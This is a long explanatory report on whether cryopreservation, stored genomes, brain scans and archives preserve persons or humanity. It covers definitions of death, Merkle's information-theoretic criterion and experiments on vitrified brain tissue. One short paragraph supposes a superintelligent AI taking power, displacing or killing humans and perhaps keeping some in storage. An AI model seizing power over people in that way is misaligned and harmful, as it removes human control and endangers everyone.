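# Cryopreservation, stored genomes and archives as claimed preservation of humanity

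## What is stored, and what is claimed for it

Cryopreservation is the storage of biological material at temperatures so low that chemical change almost stops. Fertility clinics keep sperm and embryos this way, and some zoos keep cells from endangered animals. Since 1967, several hundred people have had their bodies or brains stored after legal death in the hope that later medicine can bring them back, a practice called cryonics. Other projects store information instead of tissue, by writing the human genome into glass, mapping the wiring of brains, or putting records of a civilization somewhere likely to outlast it.

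In this report, a store is any lasting holding of human bodies, brains, cells, genome sequences, brain scans or records. Its custodian is whoever controls it and decides whether to revive anything in it. Revival means using what the store holds to make a living person, either biological or emulated on a computer.

This report assesses the claim that keeping something in storage counts as the survival of a person, or of humanity itself. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the material will last or that someone may one day find a use for it, but descriptions of such storage often shift from the weaker claim to the stronger. For instance, the cryonics provider Tomorrow.bio advertises that it will "preserve you for however long it takes" until medicine can extend your life. The provider stores a body, and whether that preserves the person is in dispute.

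### Bodies and brains

Igor Artyukhov, science director of the Russian provider KrioRus, counted 740 people in cryonic storage worldwide in October 2026, including 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported the count in *俄罗斯在全球“人体冷冻”数量上位居第二* (2026). Because the count comes from a single provider, it is useful for little more than indicating the scale of the practice.

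The idea took hold in 1964, when Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, argued in *The Prospect of Immortality* that if single cells could survive freezing, whole people might too. Three years later the Cryonics Society of California stored the first client, the psychology professor James Bedford. *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever's history of the field, describes how the society relied on grieving relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, ran out of money and let all its clients thaw except Bedford, who is still in storage. Later providers took payment up front, but none of them has revived anyone.

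Cold preserves because it slows chemical reactions. Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that every drop of 10 °C halves the reaction rate. By that rule, cooling to −196 °C in liquid nitrogen halves the rate about 22 times, so decay that would ordinarily take one second takes 48 days. But as tissue freezes, ice crystals draw water out of the cells and crush them. Single cells in a vial can survive this. A kidney frozen the same way fails on thawing even though most of its cells survive, because the ice has torn the connections between them.

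Vitrification avoids ice formation. Technicians replace the blood with a cryoprotectant, a chemical antifreeze, raising the concentration gradually because a sudden dose would damage the cells osmotically. At a high enough concentration, the water no longer crystallizes at any temperature. Instead, it solidifies into a glass as it cools, which holds the molecules roughly where they were.

Chemical fixation preserves the shape of soft tissue even without deep cold. An aldehyde such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde forms crosslinks between neighbouring proteins and turns the tissue into something like a firm gel. Brain banks have used the method for decades, but it kills the cells by every current test of viability. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) describes aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines fixation with cold storage.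 Glutaraldehyde is used first to lock the structure, then cryoprotectant is added and the brain is cooled. Nobody expects a brain in this state to wake up on warming. The client is betting that structure is what matters, and that some later technology can repair it molecule by molecule or copy it into a computer.

Sparks Brain Preservation already sells fixation, and its *Services* page lists prices of $45,000 for a brain and $100,000 for a whole body. The American company Nectome makes bolder promises. In *Less Dead* (2026), Aurelia Song announced Nectome's procedure, which fixes the entire body, adds cryoprotectant and stores the result at −32 °C, far warmer than liquid nitrogen. Song says that it can preserve every synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another, but concedes that the technology to revive the person does not exist. The procedure has to start within twelve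 minutes of death, so a client must schedule it around medical aid in dying. That is much sooner than Nectome managed when it first tried its technique on a human brain, in February 2018. The team began two and a half hours after the woman's death, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

### Living cells and embryos

Frozen cells, unlike frozen bodies, are alive when they thaw. The English biologist Christopher Polge showed this with sperm in 1949, and three years later he reported chicks hatched from eggs fertilized with frozen sperm.

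The best-known collection of this kind is the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, started in 1975. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance (2025) reports that the collection holds living cell lines from more than 11,500 individual animals of 1,337 species, along with embryos, eggs and sperm, all in liquid nitrogen. Fertility clinics keep very early human embryos in much the same way. Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos are the only stored human material that has so far produced a living person, and in every case a living woman carried the pregnancy.

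### Genomes on durable media

A genome is the full sequence of an organism's DNA, which in humans is about three billion letters long and uses a four-letter alphabet. It contains inherited instructions for building and running a body, but no record of what the organism did or learned. Because the sequence is information, it can be stored in any medium that can hold text.

In 2024 a team under Peter Kazansky at the University of Southampton used ultra-fast lasers to write a full human genome into a silica disc, in voids with features as small as 20 nanometres. According to the university's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), the largest discs can hold 360 terabytes for billions of years and withstand temperatures of up to 1000 °C. At two bits a letter, a human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, so one of these discs could hold several hundred thousand genomes.

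The team hopes the crystal could serve as a blueprint for bringing humanity back from extinction, "should science allow". The university acknowledges in its statement that nobody can currently make a human, a plant or an animal from genetic information alone. The nearest precedent it cites is the synthetic bacterium that Craig Venter's team created in 2010. Kazansky describes such work as putting synthetic DNA into an existing cell, which the crystal does not supply.

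The disc carries some instructions in the form of a visual key, which the team engraved above the data. The key shows the chemical elements of life, the four DNA bases, the double helix and how a chromosome fits into a cell, with drawings of a man and a woman in homage to the plaques on NASA's Pioneer spacecraft. Nobody knows what might find the disc, or whether the finder could read it. Smithsonian magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal Will Store Our Genome* reports that Thomas Heinis, a data researcher at Imperial College London who took no part in the work, admired the engineering but doubted that the vision was viable.

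### Brain scans and records

The connectome is the map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. Many neuroscientists think long-term memory depends on this wiring. But McKenzie and colleagues argue that the map alone is probably not enough, because receptors, ion channels and other molecules at each point also affect what the circuit does. A scan made for revival would have to record those molecules too, or allow someone to infer them.

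Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is the proposal to run a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. In the usual version, technicians would slice a preserved brain and image it in molecular detail, and software would reconstruct the tissue as it was before death and preservation damaged it. The resulting model would then run with a robot body or a simulated one. No one has come close to doing this for a human being.

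Eon Systems, a company Song helped found, runs a simulation based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. Each neuron is a very simple unit that accumulates input, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The program estimates roughly which way the brain would steer and moves a simulated body in that direction. Some readers of *Less Dead* thought Eon's announcement had overstated the result, and Song replied that it was a "partial upload", not a full one.

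Other projects use ordinary personal records instead of the brain. In the 2014 book *Virtually Human*, the biotech executive Martine Rothblatt argued for "mindclones", conscious software avatars of particular people. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists their current status as "Available in unconscious formats". The claims made for cultural archives are more modest. The Southampton disc is stored in one such archive, the Memory of Mankind, a time capsule in a salt cave at Hallstatt, Austria. The archive's name refers to the memory of humanity as a whole rather than that of any particular person.

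### Persons, species and cultures

A store might preserve particular people, with their memories and characters. It might preserve the species, in the sense that living humans could exist again. Or it might preserve a culture, meaning the languages, skills, stories and institutions that people hand on. It can preserve one of these without the others. A frozen embryo, for example, could develop into a living human, but it contains no memories or culture.

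Linda Archerd's fertility treatment in the early 1990s produced four embryos. One became a daughter, born in 1994, and the other three were stored. Archerd did not want to discard them or donate them anonymously, so she signed up with a Christian "embryo adoption" charity, as Progress Educational Trust's *Baby born from embryo frozen for 30 years* recounts. Lindsey and Tim Pierce of Ohio adopted one of them, and their son Thaddeus was born on 26 July 2025. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* says the embryo was stored for at least 31 years and 56 days.

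This worked completely as a way to produce a living person from a frozen embryo. But suppose everyone alive in 1994 had died in the meantime and a machine had carried the pregnancy. The child would have had none of their memories, and no language until somebody taught him one. The store would have preserved the species, if only through one member, but none of the people who had lived and nothing they knew.

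If an embryo is already a person, as some people believe, then the freezer did preserve a particular person, Thaddeus. But the embryo had no life to remember, and the clients of cryonics providers are paying to preserve people who have one.

Claims about stored genomes often blur this distinction. The university's statement about the memory crystal speaks of restoring humanity. In Technology Networks' *5D Memory Crystal Could Preserve Human DNA for Billions of Years*, Kazansky goes further, referring to the "reconstruction of a person", "information immortality" and safeguarding human identity. But identical twins begin with the same genome and are two people, and if one dies, the other's survival does not preserve the one who died. Even if a stored genome could yield a living human, that human would be roughly the donor's late-born twin.

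Preserved brains raise the opposite problem, because they could hold culture but leave no one alive to practise it, and a fixed brain cannot have children. If a well-preserved brain retains a person's memories, it also retains what that person knew of a language, a trade or a town, so several hundred brains could hold a good deal of culture. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* makes this part of its case, arguing that civilization has always advanced through better collective memory and that individual minds belong in it.

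### Who makes these claims, and why

The most insistent advocates of preservation are people who expect to die and want to live. The cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle writes that he is terminally ill "along with all of humanity". He rejects the description of cryonics as freezing the dead, arguing that if a future physician can revive the patient, today's physician was wrong to pronounce death. Many in the field base this argument on information-theoretic death, the point at which no possible technology could infer the memories and personality that the brain once held. Merkle treats cryonics as a clinical trial whose results will arrive in a century, and asks whether the reader would rather be in the cryonics group or the control group, which is buried or cremated. That is a fair way to put the choice to someone already dying, who loses little but money if cryonics fails. It does not carry over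 to humanity as a whole, which is not yet dying and has more to lose if it wrongly relies on stored material for protection.

Conservationists claim less for the cells they bank. They store them because species are disappearing faster than anyone can protect their habitats, and because the cells may restore genetic variety to shrunken populations. Megan Owen of the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance calls nature the most powerful biodiversity bank and treats the freezers as a complement to it. The builders of long-term archives have a medium that will outlast any institution and are looking for something worth writing on it.

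More recent writers discuss artificial intelligence. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI might find better uses for the Earth and that all humans might die. Others ask what an AI that took power would do with the humans it displaced, and whether it might keep some in storage. Such storage would be one route to an archive-only outcome, in which no human is alive but human bodies, cells or records remain.

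Judging any of these claims has to start with whether a person in storage is dead or only legally dead. That depends partly on what is stored, so the next questions are whether a preserved brain still contains its owner's memories, whether running a scan or an avatar would bring back that person or create somebody new, and what frozen cells or a genome could actually produce. Only then does it make sense to ask whether a species that exists solely in storage is extinct. The chance of revival comes next. It depends on the tissue and on custodians, who may be AIs and who must keep the store intact for a very long time and then want to open it. Finally, if revival is possible but nobody is bound to attempt it, how much better is that than extinction, and could it be worse?

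## Deciding whether a preserved person is dead

For most of history, doctors judged whether a patient was dead by checking for a pulse and breathing. Two advances in the mid-twentieth century made those signs unreliable. Mechanical ventilators could keep air moving through the lungs of people whose brains had stopped working, so a patient with no prospect of waking might still have a pulse. Chest compressions, which hospitals adopted after 1960, could sometimes restart a heart that had stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that loss of brain function should also count as death.

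Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a US model law of 1980, a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" (Maine Legislature, *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, 1983). Pope reports in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted the act and that the rest have similar rules. Doctors determine the vast majority of deaths by the circulatory and respiratory test.

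Some people whom doctors have declared brain dead do not meet the second test as written, because parts of their brains still work (Michigan Public, 2024). The test's drafters also believed that the brain coordinated the body's functions, and that a body without a working brain would soon fail. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, they were wrong, and biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. If so, doctors need another reason to call such a patient dead. The most likely one is that the patient's mind is permanently gone. Anyone who accepts that reason partly agrees with cryonics advocates, who also care about the mind and regard the rest of the body as repairable.

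### Permanent and irreversible loss

Both legal tests depend on the word "irreversible", yet doctors do not usually check for irreversibility. Suppose a woman with terminal cancer has signed a do-not-resuscitate order, and her heart stops in hospital. A team with a defibrillator might revive her for several minutes afterwards, but nobody tries because she has refused resuscitation. After five minutes a doctor pronounces her dead. Her loss of circulation is permanent, meaning that it will not be reversed, but it may not yet be irreversible, meaning that it cannot be reversed.

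The neurologist James Bernat defends this practice in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010). Loss of circulation is permanent when circulation will not restart by itself and nobody is going to restart it. Irreversible loss then follows quickly and inevitably, so Bernat treats permanence as a perfect stand-in for irreversibility that a doctor can establish sooner. An earlier determination matters for organ donation because surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead, and the organs deteriorate during the wait.

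For *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, donation specialists Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries. The panel agreed that death is the permanent absence of brain function, whatever the cause, but not that this should be the legal definition everywhere. It also agreed on a five-minute wait after circulation stops. In the largest study the paper cites, the longest delay before a heart restarted unaided was 4 minutes 20 seconds.

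Critics object that whether a loss of circulation is permanent depends on other people's plans. Suppose two women are in the same condition five minutes after their hearts stop, but only the first has a do-not-resuscitate order, and a team resuscitates the second in the sixth minute. A doctor who goes by permanence has to say that at five minutes the first woman was dead and the second was not. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium on such donation, answers that death is a state of a body, so two bodies in the same state must both be dead or both be alive. Bioethics Today's *Are Organ Donors Really Dead* adds that a valid decision not to resuscitate does not justify pronouncing death while the brain could still recover. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states, offered both "permanent" and "irreversible" as options in a 2023 draft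 revision of its definition of death. It paused the work that summer because the debate had become so contentious.

In a hospital, the dispute concerns a few minutes whose outcome everyone knows. Cryonics extends that period to decades or centuries, and the outcome is unknown. The Independent Cryonics Educators Program's *The various meanings of "death"* concludes that, by the permanence test, a stored man whom a custodian one day revives was never dead. But if the custodian lets him thaw, the test implies that he was dead all along, even though the tissue in the tank today is the same in both cases. The test is therefore not much use to someone who has to judge the store now, because its result depends on a decision nobody has made yet.

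Organ donation and cryonics teams also have conflicting requirements after death is pronounced. Procaccio's panel insists that donation teams keep blood away from the donor's brain, because restoring the flow would undo the diagnosis, whereas cryonics teams want to restore it. Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death* quotes a 2005 article by Whetstine and colleagues, who describe teams putting newly pronounced clients on a ventilator and a chest-compression machine. Some of the clients moved, or their pupils reacted. Whetstine and colleagues asked whether such people were alive again or had never been dead. In their program, the educators acknowledge the awkwardness of seeking a legal definition that lets teams start without delay while holding that a client who was truly dead would not be worth preserving.

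### Merkle's argument

Merkle published his definition of information-theoretic death in 1992. He proposed that a person is dead if and only if the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that it is "no longer possible in principle to recover them".

Merkle's argument starts from the history of resuscitation. Doctors once took a stopped heart to mean death, but now they try to restart it. He concludes that the criteria for death at any given time summarize the conditions doctors cannot yet treat. The criteria are reliable enough that people declared dead rarely wake up, but doctors cannot use them to tell what later medicine could do.

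Merkle then needs something that later medicine could not undo. He argues that a mind depends on a particular brain, and that a finite description can capture a brain completely because it is a physical object of limited size. In a longer paper in *Cryonics* (1994), he estimates that a record with 100 bits for every atom in the brain, stored using ten atoms of memory per bit, would fill somewhat more than a cubic metre. Nobody can build or fill such a memory, but Merkle argues that no law of physics forbids it.

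Losing function is different from losing structure. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working at once, but the pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort someone could repair the machine with its data intact. The 1994 paper describes a frozen brain in the same way, as a set of atoms in the wrong places. A technology that could move atoms could put them back, provided enough information survived to work out where they belonged. Only the loss of that information would be irreparable.

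Merkle compares preservation with cremation. Suppose two men die of the same kind of heart attack, and both are clinically and legally dead. A crematorium burns one man's body, while a team preserves the other's brain by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which keeps the synapses in place. Merkle accepts that cremation destroys a person as thoroughly as officials destroy classified documents when they burn them and stir the ashes. But he argues that the man whose brain was preserved has probably not reached information-theoretic death.

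The argument establishes that a brain can stop working without losing everything that made it a particular person's brain. The further claim that only that loss could make a death final depends on the premise that a person is whatever a description of the brain captures. This premise is disputable because a description can be copied, and the copy might be a new person.

Merkle's definition also has an odd consequence for people with late-stage dementia. The disease can destroy much of the structure that held a woman's memories and personality while she still eats, smiles and feels pain. If the destruction went far enough, she would be dead under the definition, though hardly anyone would consider her dead. Loss of information is therefore a poor general definition of death, but it works better for deciding when a person whose brain has already stopped is beyond recovery.

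### Bodies that stop and start again

Surgeons repairing the aorta above the heart sometimes cool the patient and stop the circulation completely, a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The educators' program reports patients at 18 °C, and one at 9 °C, whose brains had no electrical activity and who recovered without neurological harm. During the operation, such a patient has no heartbeat, breathing or measurable brain activity. She does not meet the legal definition of death only because it requires the loss of function to be irreversible. Doctors who suspect brain death in a cold patient must rewarm her before testing for it.

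Some animals appear to stop their metabolism, a state the biochemist David Keilin called cryptobiosis. Tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, dry out and revive when they get wet. Some species of rotifer, another microscopic animal, have revived after as long as nine years in this state, according to Nautilus' *The Animals That Exist Between Life and Death*. A frozen human embryo can also be in cryptobiosis. The usual test for metabolism is to feed an organism radioactively labelled glucose and look for labelled carbon dioxide. This test can detect metabolism at 0.01 per cent of the normal rate, and it detects none in dried nematode worms.

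These are all cases of suspended animation, a pause that the organism can end itself or that someone already knows how to end. In adult humans the pause lasts about an hour, and nobody has shown that it can last a week. These cases show that a person can survive a complete stop in brain activity, but not that a cryopreserved client has survived one.

The experiment that cast the most doubt on the brain criterion used pigs. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) connected the arteries of brains from a slaughterhouse to a pumping system, BrainEx, four hours after death. The system pumped a cell-free, oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains at body temperature for six hours. For comparison, the team perfused some brains with a plain control fluid and left others alone.

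A good deal came back:

- Fluid flowed through the small vessels again, and the arteries widened in response to a drug.
- The brains consumed oxygen and glucose and gave off carbon dioxide.
- Immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin.
- Neurons in slices cut from the brains afterwards could still fire.

Tissue was breaking down in the comparison brains but held up better in the BrainEx brains. Even so, electrodes on the surface of the BrainEx brains recorded a flat line throughout, with none of the organized activity that goes with awareness.

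The flat line is hard to interpret because the fluid contained drugs that block neural activity. The team washed these drugs out before testing the slices. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who took no part in the work, was "very confident" that the brains were not conscious. That is a fair conclusion about those six hours, but it doesn't establish what the brains might have done without the blockers. The team had anaesthetics ready in case organized activity appeared. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom the team had consulted on ethics, thought the tissue was no longer clearly dead and "not exactly alive either".

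A later experiment did bring back brain waves. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, pumped a blood-based fluid through isolated pig brains and added a working pig liver to the circuit. The outcome depended on how long each brain had gone without blood:

| Time without blood flow | Brain waves during six hours of perfusion |
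|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Returned in all five brains and lasted to the end in four |
| 50 minutes | Returned in all five brains and lasted to the end in all five |
| 60 minutes | Present in every brain for 3–4 hours, then faded |
| 240 minutes | None |

A brain is usually estimated to tolerate five to eight minutes without circulation. Brain waves of this kind are far from a working mind, and Guo's team says that brain function still needs a full assessment. Even so, a doctor who tells a family that a brain is beyond recovery twenty minutes after the heart stopped is describing what the hospital's equipment can do, and the brain may still be recoverable by other means.

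### Neither alive nor dead

Many philosophers who have written on suspended animation deny that a well-preserved person who is not dead must be alive. Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, illustrates the problem with a dried-out tardigrade named Grady. Grady seems not to be alive, because nothing is happening in him, but he also seems not to be dead, because he is undamaged and will be walking about in a few months. It also seems that everything is either alive or dead, so at least one of these three claims must be false.

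Philosophers disagree about whether Grady is alive, dead or neither. Steven Luper holds that he is alive because he still has the capacity for life. Jack Wilson holds that he is dead. Fred Feldman, Gilmore and several others hold that he is neither. Gilmore argues that living, like digesting or breathing, requires actual activity and not just the capacity for it. He also argues that there is nothing strange about being neither alive nor dead, since a toaster is neither.

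On Gilmore's account, a thing dies when it is no longer undergoing the processes of life and is no longer capable of them. By this definition, a tardigrade that dries out has stopped living but has not died, because it can still revive. It dies only when it loses that capacity, for example when a rock crushes it.

Some cryonics writers want the same status for their clients. *The Third State* compares the discovery to that of plasma, which did not fit the old list of solids, liquids and gases. But Gilmore considers Grady "capable", and therefore not dead, because he can resume his life "without first being repaired". A frozen embryo passes that test, but a cryonics client fails it because the body would first need repair for the damage caused by the fatal illness, a period without blood flow, toxic antifreeze and, in some cases, fixation.

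A patient in cardiac arrest also needs help to restart, and there is no sharp line between prompting a body and mending it, as an advocate might point out. But if "capable" covers rebuilding someone molecule by molecule, then even a tardigrade crushed under a rock may qualify, as long as its pieces are in roughly the right order. Almost everything that people ordinarily call dead would then count as awaiting treatment. The third status fits suspended animation well, but I would not extend it to anyone now in cryonic storage without much better evidence that the damage is slight.

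*Matters of Life and Death*, which takes the cryonics side, argues that an uncertain prognosis is not enough to make an unconscious person dead, because many intensive care patients would then count as dead. This shows that doubt about revival does not amount to death. But it leaves open whether a cryopreserved person is dead, since an intensive care patient's cells are still working, unlike a cryopreserved person's.

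Whether a preserved person is dead also affects whether that person is still in the tank. In *When do things die?*, Gilmore lists David Hershenov among those who hold that things cease to be present when they die, and Feldman among those who reject this. The standard example is Lenin. If Hershenov is right, the display case in Red Square holds a corpse or some remains but not Lenin, while on Feldman's view it may hold Lenin, who is dead. Likewise, if a stored client is dead and Hershenov is right, the client is not in the tank, and a successful revival would have to bring back someone who had stopped being there. If the client is neither alive nor dead, both sides can agree that the client is still in the tank.

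Whether a preserved person is dead may also affect a custodian's duties. Merkle observes that the obligation to look after a patient ends at death. Gilmore suspects that taking organs from a patient in cryptobiosis would be as wrong as taking them from a living one. If so, a client who is neither dead nor alive has some claim to care.

### Objections to the information criterion

The most practical objection is that nobody can apply Merkle's criterion until neuroscientists know how the brain stores memory. Mike Darwin, a long-time cryonics researcher, replies in *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?* that a complete theory is unnecessary. Only a limited number of structures and molecules could encode memory, he argues, and microscopes can increasingly show whether they are intact. If none of them remains, the person is gone.

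This reply can confirm that a cremated or fully decomposed brain is beyond recovery, but it cannot confirm that a brain is recoverable. In many stored brains, some candidates have probably survived and others have not, and Darwin's method cannot settle those cases until someone knows which candidates mattered. A doctor could not sign a death certificate on that basis. Merkle could fairly answer that he is defining death, and that doctors can use some easier sign to detect it. But then his definition cannot replace the signs they use now.

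Information can also disappear gradually. A brain might retain memories of childhood but lose those of the last ten years, or retain a person's temperament but lose every name they knew. Merkle's definition sets no threshold for how much loss counts as death. His defenders can say that living people forget most of what happens to them and survive, and that dying is gradual under every criterion, with doctors choosing a cutoff for convenience. Some advocates would let each person decide in advance which losses should count as death. That could work in a storage contract, but it would be an odd rule for a court, because two people could have identical damage and only one of them be dead.

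The third complaint is that the criterion makes whether someone is dead today depend on inventions that may never arrive. Merkle has a good answer, which is that the criterion depends on what physical law allows, whether or not anyone ever builds it. In the 1994 paper he argues that current knowledge of physics and chemistry should be enough to settle the question. By this criterion, a cremated man remains dead however much technology improves. Merkle concedes that the verdict would have to change if physicists turned out to be wrong about the limits, for example if time travel were feasible.

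But read strictly, the "in principle" in Merkle's test might mean that even the cremated man is not dead. On the usual understanding of physics, the basic laws never destroy information, so the ash, smoke, heat and light from a cremation would together still determine what had burned. To count the man as dead, Merkle has to mean that no machine anyone could build would gather up the pieces, which makes the test depend on the limits of technology again. The criterion still separates a cremated brain from a well-fixed one by a very wide margin, but the line between them is less exact than "in principle" suggests.

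### A man vitrified an hour after his heart stopped

Suppose a man's heart stops at noon, at room temperature. Nobody tries to resuscitate him, and a doctor pronounces him dead at ten past. A cryonics team reaches him at one o'clock and vitrifies him.

A man who has gone an hour without blood flow while his body was warm is dead by the legal test of heart and lungs. Almost any doctor would agree, and so would any court. A hospital has practically no chance of restoring him. The chance of revival depends heavily on temperature. Merkle quotes the resuscitation specialist Sam Parnia on a Japanese girl who was revived after more than three hours, but she was cold.

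He was dead under the permanence test about five minutes after noon, because his heart would not restart on its own and nobody intended to restart it. The team's machines undermined that diagnosis if they then pumped blood through his brain, and it was false if a custodian revives him in two hundred years.

The brain test gives a less certain answer. According to Shemie and Gardiner's *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* (2018), the man's electrical brain activity and consciousness stopped within about thirty seconds, but it is unclear how long blood flow must stop before recovery is impossible. At one hour, the brains in Guo's experiment still produced waves for a while. A strict doctor therefore could not be certain at one o'clock that every function of the man's brain was lost beyond recovery, though no hospital has a machine that would recover them. Once he is vitrified,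 nobody can test him, because doctors must rewarm a cold patient before testing, and rewarming him with present methods would ruin him.

On Gilmore's account, the preserved man is certainly not alive in the tank, because nothing is metabolizing. He is probably also dead, because he could not resume his life without extensive repair. If so, he died before the team finished its work, and it preserved a dead man. Someone who agrees with Hershenov would add that the man himself is not in the tank.

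Only Merkle's criterion leaves real doubt about whether the man is dead. Merkle points out that neurons and synapses remain identifiable for several hours after the heart stops, which suggests that the man had not reached information-theoretic death when the team arrived. Whether he reached it afterwards depends on how much damage the hour had done, how well the cryoprotectant flowed through his blood vessels, and whether enough survived to work out what he remembered.

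## Checking whether a preserved brain still holds a person's memories

Patients keep their memories after aortic surgery in which deep cooling stops their brains' electrical activity. Memories must therefore be stored in something that persists while no neurons are firing. Many neuroscientists look for it in the synapses, including which neurons they connect, how strongly each one transmits signals, and which molecules set that strength.

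If memories are stored in the structure of synapses, a preserved brain keeps them only if that structure survives. A synapse is about 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair, and a human brain has hundreds of trillions of them. Nobody knows how to read a person's memories from this structure, so researchers use easier tests. Some warm the tissue to see whether it works again, and others use an electron microscope to see whether they can trace the connections between neurons. A brain could pass either test and still have lost memories.

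### Restarting the tissue

In the 1960s Isamu Suda's group froze cat brains at −20 °C and reported some electrical activity after years of storage. But freezing breaks synapses, and for decades nobody restored normal signalling in adult brain tissue. German, Akdaş and colleagues came close to doing so in mice (*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, 2026).

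The team, based in Erlangen, Germany, cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming new memories. It soaked them in rising concentrations of V3, a mixture of dimethyl sulfoxide, ethylene glycol, formamide and a polymer, until the solution held 59 grams of these chemicals per 100 millilitres. It then cooled the slices on a copper cylinder chilled with liquid nitrogen, because plunging them straight into the nitrogen would have cracked them. It stored the slices for 10 minutes to 7 days at a temperature low enough to stop their molecules moving around. Finally, the team rewarmed them at about 80 °C a second and washed the chemicals out in steps.

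The antifreeze concentration had to be kept within a narrow range. Below 58 grams per 100 millilitres, some ice formed during cooling. At 65 grams, no ice formed even when the slices warmed slowly, but the chemicals cut the tissue's oxygen use by more than half. At 59 grams, oxygen use fell from 173 picomoles a minute to 135 before any deep cooling, and it was 131 in slices that had also been vitrified. So nearly all the measured harm to respiration came from the antifreeze rather than the extreme cold.

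The most telling result concerns long-term potentiation, in which synapses that carry a burst of strong input to a neuron can stay stronger long afterwards. Neuroscientists widely regard this as a basis of learning. German's team gave the slices two one-second bursts of stimulation and measured the response about an hour later. It had risen to 158 per cent of its starting level in fresh slices and 138 per cent in vitrified slices (P = 0.072). If vitrification made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred. The usual cutoff is five, so the team reports no significant difference.

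The comparison used only eight fresh slices and seven vitrified ones, too few to rule out a real loss, and the measured gain was a third smaller after vitrification. The tissue clearly worked again, but with some changes. At a second type of synapse, potentiation rose from 125 per cent to 148 per cent (P = 0.021), and one type of neuron needed more current to fire.

The experiment did not test any stored memory. Potentiation shows that a synapse can still change. But if a mouse's memories are in its synapses, they depend on how strong each synapse was before the slice went into storage. Vitrification could have scrambled those strengths, and the slice would still have shown potentiation.

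Some of the other measurements are some evidence against scrambling. The tiny spines that carry many of the synapses were about as dense and as long as in fresh tissue, and in brains vitrified whole the balance between excitatory and inhibitory signals had not changed. But these are averages, and individual synapses could have changed without affecting them. A direct test would be to train an animal, vitrify its brain and look for the learned response afterwards. A brain slice can't show learned behavior, so the test would need either a revived animal or a way to recognize a particular memory in the tissue.

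Whole brains were much harder to preserve than slices. The cryoprotectant has to enter through the blood vessels, and their tight lining, the blood-brain barrier, lets water out faster than it lets cryoprotectant in. Raising the concentration gradually, which had worked for slices, shrank the brains to 45 per cent of their normal weight, and no synapse responded afterwards. The team did better by alternating full-strength cryoprotectant with a carrier solution that put some of the water back, leaving the brains at about 70 per cent of normal weight.

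Even with the improved method, only one run in three produced usable tissue. The team kept those brains in the skull at −140 °C for one to eight days, then sliced them before recording, so nobody has seen a vitrified mouse brain work as a whole. In the slices, potentiation at the one type of synapse tested was the same as in fresh tissue. German and colleagues acknowledge that these results may be best cases, because they left out the brains that showed no activity.

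Nobody knows how long the recovered cells would have lasted, either. Brain slices of this kind deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without being vitrified, so the experiment had to end by then. The team also warns that its results have limited bearing on cryonics, because the experiment did not reproduce what happens to a brain around the time of death.

Human tissue has since passed a similar test. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* (Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. After vitrification and rewarming, their electrical activity was similar to that of untreated organoids, and preliminary evidence suggests that they can be stored for over a year. This removes one possible worry, that human neurons might be unusually fragile. But the organoids had no memories to test, and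 they were small enough to preserve with a method developed for eggs and embryos.

### Following the wiring

To trace the connections between neurons, a researcher shaves a block of tissue a few nanometres at a time, photographs each fresh surface with an electron microscope, and stacks the pictures into a three-dimensional image. Tissue is called traceable if it is preserved well enough that someone can start at a synapse and follow the two branches that meet there through the block. They can't follow a branch past a point where membranes have broken or merged.

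Pictures from cryonics researchers had shown synapses, but they were single frames of badly shrunken tissue, and nobody could tell which branch belonged to which cell. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth and his Brain Preservation Foundation set a stricter standard for a $100,000 prize. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* states that the pattern of synaptic connections across a whole large mammal brain had to survive in a form that would last over 100 years.

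Aurelia Song, then at the research company 21st Century Medicine, won the award in 2018 with a pig brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, working with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* announced the result. Hayworth, one of the judges, watched Song work for three days, put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever they were out of his sight, and did the imaging himself. He and a second judge, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images. Nobody can image a whole pig brain in such detail, so the judges looked at randomly chosen spots. Their verdict on the whole brain is therefore an inference, though random sampling makes it a reasonable one.

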